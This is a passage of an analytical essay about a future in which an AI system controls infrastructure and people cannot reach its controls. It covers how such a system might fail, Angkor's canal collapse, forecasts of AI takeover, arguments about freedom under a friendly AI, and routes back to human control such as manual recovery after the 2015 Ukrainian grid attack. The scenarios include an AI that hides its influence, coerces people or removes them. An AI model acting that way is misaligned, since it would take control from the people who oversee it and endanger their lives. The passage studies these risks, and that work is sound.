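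Researchers call widespread reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single variety. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most plants shared a trait that made them vulnerable. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 model that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. If competing firms all hire with the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method.

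Using models from different developers only partly protects against shared mistakes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that such models often share instructions, sources of evidence and training data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that check work for mistakes. Even with models from seven developers, its upper estimate of β is 0.46, meaning that up to 46% of the mistakes one reviewer misses have a common cause. The expected range for diverse programmable electronics in the international safety standard IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05.

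The table shows how much β matters if p stays at 1% a year, there are three backups, and the system repairs any single failure by the end of the year. The figures are illustrative, because the value of 0.46 comes from reviewers who overlook mistakes, and controllers might share more or fewer of their failures.

| β | Chance that all three fail in a year | Chance that this happens within 300 years |
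|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.03% |
| 0.005 | 5 in 100,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 5 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 0.46 | 46 in 10,000 | 75% |

Other tests of language models also find shared errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong, about twice the rate a statistical model predicted from how often the models failed together on average. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and errors in the test's answer key would produce the same pattern. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) finds that copies of one model misread their teammates at the same time far more often than chance would predict, mostly because some teammates are hard for any copy to read. If controllers behave similarly, their backups would be least independent in an emergency that is hard for all of them, when a city most needs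 a backup.

Letting the controllers vote doesn't solve this. *More Agents, More Reliable?* points out that the program that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails once in 1,000 decisions, the whole arrangement fails at least that often, however many controllers vote. In an ordinary plant a human reviewer could settle disagreements, but not in one where people can't reach the controls.

A shared defect may give no warning. Many older computers, for example, store the time as a count of seconds since 1970, and that count will reach its maximum on 19 January 2038. These computers can work perfectly until then, but all those still unrepaired will reach the limit at the same moment. Programmers know about this defect because they can read the code, but people shut out of the controlling system would discover a similar one only when a service such as the water supply failed.

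The system could protect itself against a shared failure by running several AIs of different designs. But the safeguards that keep its goals stable rely on resetting and comparing copies of the same tested AI. The more the designs differ, the harder it is to be sure that they all interpret the goals alike, so reducing the risk of a shared failure may increase the risk that the goals drift.

### Software that becomes too tangled to change

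In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson argues that large software systems decay even without a hidden defect, because people keep changing them to add features or suit new hardware. These haphazard changes link parts that used to be separate, so each further change takes more work and the system becomes rigid. Programmers can tidy the software's structure, or "refactor" it, but this helps only for a time. They almost always end up writing a replacement from scratch.

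Suppose a change to one part of a program has a 5% chance of breaking each part linked to it, and every break needs another change. If each part has 10 links, each change causes half a new break on average, so one repair takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 changes. With 18 links, it takes an average of 10. Above 20 links, each change causes more than one new break on average, and the work can grow without end. The numbers are invented, but they show how only a few more links could take a program from slightly awkward to nearly impossible to repair.

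Hanson sees the same pattern in law. Legal codes grow more complicated until somebody simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did for Roman law. Napoleon later adapted Justinian's code and spread it across Europe. These fresh starts came from somebody with power over the old system, or from a conqueror, but nobody is in that position with a controlling system.

Hanson's other evidence is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but he also cites research that found a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age, which suggests that rot may slow an organisation down without killing it. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues on the decay of ancient states. He is writing about world government, and he leaves open whether one would rot and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent that.

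A reader replying to Hanson in *Can you think of exceptions?* objects that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, do not seem to rot as hand-written software does. Tasks have a lot in common, so adapting a network to a new task should usually take less effort than training another from scratch. This may be true of the AI itself, but the AI would still send its commands through ordinary software in millions of valves and switches, and that software could become tangled.

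*AGI and Lock-in* suggests how the system might do the outsider's job itself. For each new skill, it could experiment to find the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skill, and test the result. AI engineers could also design replacements for old software. The safeguards that protect the system's goals would also help. Less experienced copies could reject a bad design, and if they missed it, the institution could restart from clean copies.

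This reply holds only if the clean copies still fit the machinery they have to run. A 60-year-old copy may have no record of half the pipes. The testers must also be able to recognise a bad design, and they may miss it if they share its flaw. The system must also keep the water running during the change. It could install new software at 100 of its 10,000 sites and wait a month before going further. That would catch a defect that appears on ordinary days, but not one that appears only in a great flood.

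The reply depends on the same assumptions as the argument for stable goals: the AI is aligned, it has no serious rival, and errors are small and independent. Among outside threats, *AGI and Lock-in* expresses the most uncertainty about cybersecurity, because centralised power might let some hacks cause worldwide problems that they could not cause otherwise.

If the software did rot, the first signs would probably appear in the system's own records, as longer repairs and more changes that engineers had to undo. Residents might notice a leak that returned every few weeks, or a new district that waited years for a connection. They could list such faults without access to the controls, but they couldn't tell whether tangled software or a shortage of parts had caused them.

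### Angkor and a world that no longer fits the system

Infrastructure can also fail because conditions around it change. A controller that learned from a century of dry years might keep its reservoirs nearly full, leaving little room for the extra water when wet years came. Its forecasts of rainfall and river levels would become less accurate, and anybody with a rain gauge and some old records might notice, but by then the network could already be close to failure.

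Something like this may have happened in Angkor, the medieval capital in what is now Cambodia. By the 13th century Angkor covered about 1,000 square kilometres, and its canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs controlled floods and watered crops. Builders had extended and reused this network over some 600 years without an overall plan. *The demise of Angkor* (Penny, Zachreson and colleagues, 2018) uses archaeological maps to model the network as 617 points, such as junctions and reservoirs, connected by 1,013 canals and other links.

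In the model, a flood sends more water through the whole network, but some channels get more than others. If the water runs fast enough to wear away the bed of one channel, that channel grows and takes a larger share of the water at the fork. The neighbouring channel gets less water, which slows down and drops silt, so the channel shrinks and even more water goes into the first one.

In a simplified example, two equal channels share a river, and each flood makes the favoured channel 20% larger and the other 20% smaller. The favoured channel carries 60% of the water after one flood, 69% after two and 77% after three. The fields along the smaller channel dry out even though the river is as full as ever, and the downstream canals that it feeds also get less water.

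In the model, small floods did little damage, but damage from floods above a critical size spread through the network. It was worst near the upstream forks that took water from the rivers. Further downstream, where channels with too much water rejoined channels with too little, the changes tended to cancel out. The physical remains fit this fairly well. In the 14th century the Siem Reap canal cut down as much as 8 metres below the surrounding land, and it appears to have captured most of the natural flow of the Puok River. The climate had recently turned unusually wet after decades of drought, to which the network and probably the farmers had adjusted.

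The model has only a few adjustable settings because nobody can measure how easily the medieval canals eroded or silted up. It leaves out repair work and can't represent water bursting through a bank to cut a new channel. It includes every canal that could still have directed water, although parts of the network may have gone out of use earlier. Penny and colleagues show that the network was vulnerable to this kind of collapse, but their model can't establish that such a collapse emptied the city.

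Later evidence suggests that people may have started leaving before the network failed. Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*, studied mud from the moat around Angkor Thom, the walled centre of the city. Pollen, charcoal and soil in the mud indicate that people used the surrounding land less and less from the early 14th century. By the end of that century, plants had overgrown the moat. The network may have failed because the ruling elite had already gone and nobody maintained it.

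This makes Angkor weaker evidence that failing infrastructure can destroy a city, but it still helps in thinking about infrastructure that nobody repairs. The comparison is also limited because Angkor had no central controller to notice erosion across the network and send crews to stop it. A competent one might have saved the network. Angkor's people also had alternatives. The king's court moved south-east, near present-day Phnom Penh, and farmers in the countryside may simply have returned to older ways of growing rice. Under a worldwide system, people might have no working city to move to, and few might remember how to farm without the system.

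An article in The Conversation about the Angkor research says that networks such as roads and power grids can reach a critical state that their operators did not predict or design. It recommends spare routes and separate modules to keep failures local. A controller could build these, but they require extra materials and look wasteful in years without a disaster.

### Exhausted materials and rare shocks

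Shortages usually develop slowly enough to measure. Suppose the system has enough of some mineral for 300 years at its present rate of use. If it uses 2% more each year, the supply lasts only about 98 years. If use instead stayed constant and the system recycled 90% of the mineral from old machines, the supply would last 3,000 years.

The system's stock records would show a shortage decades ahead. People might see robots dig up old rubbish dumps or strip cables from empty buildings, although a well-run system might do this even without a shortage. Any people still working in the mines would have better evidence.

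A geomagnetic storm could damage the system within hours. The sun throws out a cloud of charged particles, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers and trip safety equipment. In March 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec within about 90 seconds, and some six million people lost power for about nine hours. A storm in 1859 was considerably stronger, but power grids did not yet exist.

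In 2012, Pete Riley put the chance of a solar storm like that of 1859 at about 12% per decade, but later estimates have put it below 2%. Over 300 years, a 12% chance per decade gives a 98% chance of at least one such storm, and a 1% chance per decade gives about 26%. Satellites can spot the cloud of solar material a day or so before it arrives, which gives a controller time to disconnect vulnerable lines. People without satellites might get a cruder warning, since strong storms make the northern lights visible much further south than usual.

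*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the AI would probably survive an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. Dust could block sunlight for several years, but a prepared system could run on nuclear power or stored energy. People would also need food, and unless the system had stored it or could produce it without sunlight, most of the population might starve while the system kept running.

### Sudden stops, slow decline and outdated purposes

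These failures would leave people in very different positions, depending on how the system broke down.

The most likely causes of a sudden stop are a shared defect and a severe storm. Such a stop could leave most of the machinery intact, along with fuel, spare parts and full warehouses, and the system could no longer resist anyone who forced open a door. But people would have only their reserve time to get the water running again. Drawings stored on the dead system would be useless, so a paper manual and a handwheel could matter more than a warehouse of parts. If people restarted the old software from a clean copy, they might bring back the defect and shut themselves out again.

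Tangled software and exhausted materials would more often cause a slow decline. If the system lost 3% of its remaining capacity each year, it would take about 23 years to lose half. People could use those years to dig wells, move closer to rivers and teach their children to farm. Districts that lost their supply early would have to learn first, while they could still trade with places the system served. However, the system would probably strip idle plants for parts to keep others running. When it finally stopped, people might have more experience than after a sudden failure, but far less usable equipment. They would also still be locked out of whatever worked.

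The system might instead keep running well for a purpose that no longer makes sense. Suppose the sea floods a coastal city and its residents move to new towns inland. The controller goes on pumping water to the empty streets because its instructions name that city. As with the ministry's outdated register of residents, the controller's tests find no fault, but the people in the new towns can see the problem at once.

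People would live near working pumps and power lines that they could not control. They could live on what leaked or try to tap a water main, but if the controller treated the tap as a leak, its robots would repair it. The machines would also keep using the rivers, mines and land that people needed to build their own supply. The harm would depend on how much the system's old purpose differed from what people now needed. A system that still fed most of them might be easier to live with than one that had stopped, but it would leave them no abandoned plants to take over, and they could not count on it ending by any particular date.

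## Where the different combinations lead

The possible futures differ in whether the controlling system provides for people and in how long it lasts, which could be anywhere from months to thousands of years. A long-lived system that provides for people gives them lasting care, while one that doesn't leaves them neglected or coerced. If the system doesn't last, it may decline slowly or collapse at once, and the survivors may or may not recover. People might also regain control while it still works.

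The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises them. Some have no controlling system. In "Libertarian Utopia", for example, people and many superintelligent machines live side by side under property rights, and in "1984" a human-led surveillance state bans some AI research. None of the twelve is about an AI that takes charge and later breaks down, so the list is mainly useful for sorting systems that last.

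### Lasting care without control

The system can keep caring for people only if its goals continue to include their welfare and it can either maintain itself or keep finding people willing to maintain it. Tegmark describes two versions of this outcome. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In "Protector God", the AI intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

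Daily life could feel free in both. A resident could choose her friends, her religion and how she spent the day, and she could sit on a council that decided where to plant trees. But if the council voted to move a reservoir, the vote might have no effect. Under a hidden system, she might never notice this limit on her influence, because a convincing engineering report would explain why the reservoir had to stay.

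The system could also decide how many people there are. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a Central Computer makes the inhabitants' bodies, stores their minds between lives, and lets only a small number of them live at any time. A well-treated population could also shrink by itself. If women have 1.5 children on average, and 2.1 would keep numbers steady, each generation is about 71% as large as the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a population of eight billion would fall to about 280 million. A system whose goal was to look after whoever was alive would have no reason to prevent this. In Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, AIs replace people entirely, but so gracefully that people regard the machines as worthy heirs.

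Lasting care ends if the system breaks down, gives control back, or stops caring.

### Lasting neglect

A system neglects people if its goals leave them out, it doesn't need them, and they don't interfere enough for it to remove them. People would live around its edges, much as foxes live around a city. They would farm land it had no use for, collect rainwater, salvage scrap, and learn which machines to avoid.

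The world fed about one billion people in 1800, before mechanised farming and artificial fertiliser. A neglected population would probably be smaller, because the system would occupy some of the best land and rivers, but it might still be stable. People who feed themselves no longer depend on the system, and they regain at least the simpler skills, so two of the scenario's four conditions would weaken over time. They might also cope better if the system broke down than people who had lived in comfort.

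A system that neglects people could also end up harming them. If it kept expanding, it might take the last farmland without any hostility. It might also come to see people as a threat or a waste of resources and get rid of them, as in Tegmark's "Conquerors" scenario.

### Lasting coercion

A system has a reason to coerce people if doing so would get it something useful, such as labour, or stop them from interfering. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an AI-run state that manages its citizens as threats or inconveniences. AI systems would write and interpret the laws, which people could no longer understand without AI help. A farmer might lose his water for breaking a rule that nobody could explain to him.

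The system might not need many robots to enforce its rules if it could make people enforce them on each other. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, recounts an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. In his imaginary society, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but none can safely be the first to stop. The system could get a similar result by cutting off food to any street that hid a saboteur, which would give the neighbours a reason to report him.

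This example is the kind of dystopia in Ord's classification that nobody wants. If a favoured group of human helpers wanted the system to stay and enforced its rules on everyone else, the result would be an enforced dystopia. A coercive regime could also become a dystopia that people desire, if the system designed the next generation to approve of it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that such a regime would need no surveillance, because nobody would rebel.

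The population would depend on how many people the system had a use for. If it needed ten million miners, it would keep ten million miners alive, but they would lose that protection once robots could do the work. It might also keep a few people for other reasons, as in Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, where an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

Coercion could last for centuries and still end. In a discussion of *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a commenter imagines a 10% chance of a permanent utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under a "Cyber-Caligula", after which the same odds apply again. The commenter objects to calling this future irreversibly ruined, since utopia eventually arrives. On these odds, people would first live through an average of nine tyrannies, or 9,000 years. The argument assumes that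 a tyranny doesn't lower the chance of utopia afterwards, but a regime that redesigned its subjects would lower it.

### Slow decline, collapse and recovery

In a slow decline, a town might have power for twelve hours a day, then for four, and then only in the hospital. Families would move towards districts that still had power.

If the decline is slow enough, the population can shrink through lower birth rates alone. Suppose everyone lives to 80 and there are equally many people of every age. About 1.25% die each year, so even with no births the population would at first fall by only that much. If the food supply falls by 5% a year with no initial surplus, some people must find other food or starve. The decline ends when the system stops or has shrunk to a size it can maintain. It also stops mattering if people learn to live without the system.

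After a collapse, people recover if enough of them survive the first weeks and they keep or rebuild the skills to run infrastructure. Most would farm and salvage at first, and workshops and small power stations might follow. If a collapse left 800 million of eight billion people alive and their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 230 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 2,300 years. Recovery could end in a second collapse, or in a new controlling system if the survivors build one.

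For generations, a collapse without recovery might look the same as one followed by recovery. Someone born 200 years afterwards could not tell whether their descendants would ever have a power grid. Without recovery, the population might stay small and steady for thousands of years, or it might die out. Even human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth. Forethought's essay gives a more than 50% chance that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually develop civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the planet remains habitable.

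### A return of human control

People might regain control if the system hands it back or they find a way to take it. Daily life could get worse at first, since the new operators would be learning on a network that millions of people relied on. A gradual handover, with the system still running most of the pumps, would protect the population better than a sudden one.

Even if people controlled the system, the outcome could be bad. In Tegmark's "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable wealth and technology, which may do good or harm depending on who is in charge. If a small group recovered the access codes, everyone else would be under that group's control instead of the system's. People could also lose control again, since the pressures that led them to delegate the first time might return.

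### A model of the long-run odds

A small model with invented numbers can combine some of these outcomes. Each century, a caring system has a 1% chance of returning control to people and a 2% chance of breaking down; otherwise it continues. After a breakdown, people recover with probability r.

The chance that control returns before any breakdown is 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.97² × 0.01 + …, which adds up to 0.01/0.03, or 1/3. A breakdown comes first in the other 2/3 of cases. The chance that people eventually run their own civilisation again is therefore

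1/3 + (2/3)r.

That is about 87% if r is 0.8 and 53% if r is 0.3. At r = 0.8, more than half of the successes come after a breakdown, in which a great many people may die.

Making the system more durable delays the end without improving these odds. If the chances of a return of control and of a breakdown in each century are both halved, the system lasts twice as long on average, but a breakdown is still twice as likely as a return. The result changes if r falls over time, as it might if people who have been excluded for longer are less able to recover. The last column of the table assumes that r starts at 0.8 and loses 2% of its value each century.

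| Chance per century of return / breakdown | Average duration of the system | Eventual recovery if r stays at 0.8 | Eventual recovery if r falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 2% | 3,300 years | 87% | 66% |
| 0.5% / 1% | 6,700 years | 87% | 56% |
| 0.1% / 0.2% | 33,000 years | 87% | 40% |

With a falling r, a sturdier system gives people more comfortable centuries and a worse chance of recovering in the end.

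People who could prepare could improve the odds in two ways. Starting from r = 0.3, doubling the chance of a return from 1% to 2% a century raises the chance of eventual recovery from 53% to 65%. Raising r to 0.8 instead brings it to 87%. On these numbers, preparing for a breakdown helps more than trying to get control back, though the comparison would change if one were much harder than the other.

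The model leaves out neglect and coercion. If the system also had a 1% chance each century of ceasing to care about people, and its control then became permanent, the chance of eventual recovery at r = 0.8 would fall from 87% to 65%. The model also treats a return of control to people as final, although they might delegate everything again.

### Published probabilities

No published forecast appears to cover the full scenario, in which people are alive but depend on a single system whose controls they cannot reach. No one has measured r or the chance that a caring system breaks down. *Until the stars burn out* provides the nearest figure, a guess at how likely a locked-in state is to end in any given year. The model's 3% a century, or about 1 in 3,300 a year, is roughly 30 times the paper's highest guess.

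Some forecasts cover neighbouring outcomes. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sketch five futures without giving any probabilities. A forecasting website turned their list into a question, Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In July 2025, 230 forecasters gave these odds:

| World | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
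| AI-Fizzle | AI soon runs out of steam and disappoints | 11.8% |
| Futurama | AI remains a tool and is good for people on the whole | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | AI brings surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite | 24.7% |
| Singularia | Self-improving AIs act like benevolent gods | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs cause human extinction through hostility or indifference | 16.5% |

By October, Metaculus forecasters gave Singularia an 18.3% chance and AI-Dystopia 26.3%. Singularia is the closest of the five outcomes to lasting care, but its definition doesn't cover whether people could overrule the AIs. AI-Dystopia involves coercion, mostly by people who own the AI. The question stays open until the end of 2049, so nobody knows how good these forecasters are at answering it.

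In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. Subtracting the two gives a rough estimate of 11% for a takeover that most people survive, which is fairly close to the scenario. The estimate is rough because the figure for deaths covers only the first ten years after people build AI that can replace human labour, while the takeover could come later. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within those ten years, a category that includes much besides AI takeover.

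Forecasts of extinction are lower and vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave 0.38%. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, so these figures don't measure the chance that billions of people survive without control.

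Researchers also disagree about how many people would survive a takeover by misaligned AI. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects large fractions of humanity to die but considers extinction unlikely, and it cautions that the subject is very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. If Levin is right, a long period of neglect with a small surviving population is one of the less likely outcomes.

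### Whether comfortable exclusion is a catastrophe

A system that treats people well but never lets them near its controls is harder to judge than one that leads to coercion or collapse, which few people would defend. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains why this case matters by comparing it to air travel. People board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. Similarly, if even a controlling system that treated people well would be a catastrophe, people could reject the whole idea without working out the odds of something worse.

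Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks people would be unfree even under a friendly AI. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only while its owner allows it, and people under a kind dictator are in the same position. For Sparrow, people can be free under a ruler only if they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Exclusion rules this out by definition. He adds that people would have a strong incentive to please the AI and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

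Pettit's later work, as Luck quotes it, defines such interference as intentional, so Sparrow's argument is strongest against a system that has intentions. A program that rejects every command because the last person with a signing key has died is more like a river that floods. Both can endanger people, but it is less clear that either dominates them.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people could become "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, partner, job and vote, and that their lives would then lose any coherent meaning. This is a serious objection to a system that takes over personal decisions, but a much weaker one to a system that runs only the infrastructure, since most people today have no say over the power grid and still find their lives meaningful.

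A second objection is that nobody could correct the system's moral mistakes. Suppose its founders believed that fish feel nothing, and it farms billions of them. If people later concluded that the fish were suffering badly, they could stop eating them but could not close the farms. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a state in which many futures remain open and people make big decisions through careful reflection, but exclusion closes off most of those futures.

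How much people would lose by being shut out of control depends on what they would otherwise achieve. According to the EA Forum, a utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone lived for ever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world designed to produce happiness could contain far more. But MacAskill expects that a civilisation which avoids catastrophe will, on average, achieve less than 10% of what is possible. If people in control would achieve 10% and the controlling system 8%, excluding people would lose 2% of what is possible, and the other 90% would have been lost anyway.

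People can object to caring systems because they are fragile, whatever their view of freedom. In the model, two-thirds of caring systems end in a breakdown, and people who have never run a waterworks are badly placed to survive one. If the risk of breakdown is 2% a century, a person who lives for 80 years has only about a 1.6% chance of seeing it happen. The danger therefore falls very unevenly, and dozens of generations might live in comfort before one suffers the breakdown.

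Someone who cares most about welfare could accept that risk. The controlling system might end hunger and war, and a mother whose child it saves from cholera may not mind who controls the water pumps. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that he would like to be "the family pet". Luck defends this position more carefully, arguing that if domination by a friendly AI is bad simply because nobody could resist it, then the existence of a perfectly good God would also be bad, which many people who value freedom don't believe.

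Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, provided they could still be stopped from doing something terrible. In his example, humanity grows decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that can overrule humanity and prevent the attack is better than one that can't. Parents also have power that their children can't resist, and few people want to abolish it. But children grow up, and courts can remove them from cruel parents. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

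A future shaped by AI could also be good because of the AIs themselves. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best possible future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. One reader of Aaronson and Barak's post feels no special tie to humans, and would count a future as good if some kind of beings led joyful and interesting lives in it. AIs could lead such lives only if they can have experiences. Bostrom, as recounted on the EA Forum, describes an advanced society full of intricate structures in which nobody is conscious. On most views of welfare, such a world would be worth nothing.

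Imagining a perfect system helps separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Suppose the system would never break down, never stop caring and never make a moral mistake. Sparrow would still object because people would live at its mercy, while Luck would have few objections left. They would disagree about whether domination harms people who get everything they need. Whether a joyful machine civilisation could make up for humanity's loss of influence is also largely a question of values. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

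Real systems would fall short of that ideal, and much of the remaining dispute is about how far. The two sides need to know how likely the system is to fail, whether people would govern themselves better, and whether AIs are conscious. Someone who cares only about welfare should oppose comfortable exclusion if recovery after a breakdown is unlikely enough, while someone who values self-government might still accept it if the alternative were nuclear war.

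The welfare argument also supports having a system care for people more clearly than it supports keeping them from its controls. A system that people could correct or remove would pump the same water and cure the same diseases. Shutting people out improves their lives only if they would otherwise misuse the controls, as the frightened humans do in Luck's example.

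## How people could correct or replace the system

People who had lost the controls could get them back in four ways: using a legal procedure that the system still obeys, building their own infrastructure beside it, bargaining for the return of some functions, or rebuilding after it breaks down. Each way undoes the scenario's conditions in a different order.

| Way back | What has to change first | What changes next | What may never change |
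|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful amendment | Exclusion: somebody regains the right to give orders | Human capacity: people learn which orders to give | Central control and dependence, if people are content with them |
| Parallel infrastructure | Human capacity: people learn to build and run plants | Dependence, one service at a time, then central control | Exclusion from the old system |
| Negotiated return | Human capacity, in the function that people want back | Exclusion and central control, for that function | Dependence on the functions that the system keeps |
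| Rebuilding after a breakdown | Central control, which ends when the system stops | Human capacity, then dependence | Exclusion from any machines that stay locked |

### Amending the system's instructions

A lawful amendment can work only if people are less completely shut out of the system than they think. Suppose the founders wrote a rule into the controlling system that if every key-holder dies, any 30 of the 40 districts can elect new ones. Nobody uses the rule for a century, and most people forget it. People could still use it to regain control if somebody finds it, the districts can organise an election and count the votes themselves, and the system can receive the result.

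The new key-holders would have access to the controls before they knew how to use them. Their first order should be small and easy to reverse, such as raising the water pressure in one street, and they should check the result with a gauge that the system doesn't control. They could then order the system to let apprentices into its plants and train them.

The water would keep running throughout, so this is probably the safest way for the population to regain control. It would not work if the system ignored valid orders.

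### Building a second supply

People who can't control the system can try to become independent of it. They could learn the basic skills by working on wells and hand pumps, which don't rely on the system, before attempting a waterworks or a small power station.

Suppose that each year people build enough water plants to supply 5% of a city's normal demand, while 4% of the capacity they have built wears out. They can supply 30% of demand after about seven years, but need about 40 years to supply all of it. If they build only 3% a year, they reach 30% after about 13 years and never get past 75%, because by then plants wear out as fast as people build them.

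Reaching 30% of normal supply without the controlling system could matter more than reaching 100%. With strict rationing, 30% might keep everyone alive if the system stopped, so people could risk shutting it down or opposing it long before they could replace it.

The second supply has to be independent of the first. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. A new waterworks powered by the controlling system's grid would stop when the grid did. The system also has to avoid interfering with the new plants, which it might not do if they draw on the same river. Even if the replacement worked, people might never regain access to the old system, which would still occupy some of the best sites.

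### Taking back one function at a time

The United States and Panama negotiated a return of this kind for the Panama Canal. Under a treaty signed in 1977, they ran the canal jointly from 1979 until Panama took full control on 31 December 1999. During those 20 years, Panamanians took over more and more of the skilled jobs, and ships kept using the canal.

The handover depended on the old operator being willing to train its successors. Both sides also had reason to keep their promises, because they would keep dealing with each other and with other countries that used the canal. A population under a single controlling system would have no other countries to appeal to. It would need something to offer, such as labour or an end to sabotage, and some assurance that the system would not take back control of what it had handed over. People could partly guard against that by taking physical possession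 of each plant and disconnecting it from the system's network.

They would also have to choose what to take over first. Running the grain stores would be fairly safe, because a mistake might do little harm for days, but it would give people little independence from the system. Running the power grid would give them much more, since almost everything else needs electricity, but a beginner's mistake there would be far more dangerous. It would probably be wiser to start with one small district's power and let the system take over again if the new crew got into trouble.

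### Running things by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff. Operators at one company saw their cursors move by themselves and disconnect substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

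The attackers had also tried to prevent recovery. They disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the substations remotely, cut backup power to phone systems, and blocked one company's call centre for three hours. The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations. SANS, an American security training organisation, reports that field staff switched the substations to manual mode and reclosed the circuit breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months later.

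This is the closest real case to taking infrastructure back from a controller that is working against its owners. People succeeded because they could bypass the controller. The breakers had manual controls, and the companies still employed engineers who knew how to use them. SANS warns that utilities which rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

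The outage was also small. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), rates its effect on the power system as low because it hit only a small share of Ukraine's customers for a few hours. The engineers could draw on a national grid that still worked. If every substation in a country had gone down, far fewer engineers would have been available for each.

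### Norsk Hydro's return to manual production

Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. The company's *Update Hydro subject to cyber attack*, from the same day, reports that its Norwegian smelters were running as normal, but with more manual work. Several plants that rolled aluminium or pressed it into shapes had stopped temporarily because they couldn't connect to their production systems.

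Recovery took longest in Extruded Solutions, the division that makes the pressed shapes. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack* (2019) put the division at about 50% of normal capacity two days after the attack, with no reported safety incidents anywhere in the company. *Update on cyber attack March 28*, also from Norsk Hydro, reported that three of the division's four units had reached 80–85% after nine days. The fourth, Building Systems, had risen from 20% to 40–50% in a day. On 5 April, 17 days after the attack, Norsk Hydro reported about 90% for the three units and 75% for Building Systems. The division was still relying on many workarounds, which differed from plant to plant.

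Norsk Hydro initially announced an estimated cost of 300–350 million kroner for the first full week after the cyber-attack, mostly from lost sales and margins at Extruded Solutions. Its *Cyber-attack on Hydro* puts the total at around 800 million kroner. Staff checked every computer and server in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups.

The same attack hit the whole company, but smelting carried on almost normally while Building Systems fell to a fifth of its usual output. A society that had kept its manual skills might likewise restore some services within hours while others ran below capacity for weeks. It would need to know beforehand which services would take longer to recover.

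The BBC reported in June 2019 that retired workers came back to some Norsk Hydro plants to help run things the old way. A population shut out of its infrastructure's controls would have no such workers left within a lifetime. It would also have no outside specialists like those who helped Norsk Hydro, and no clean backups unless somebody had stored them where the controlling system couldn't alter them.

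### Practising skills before anyone needs them

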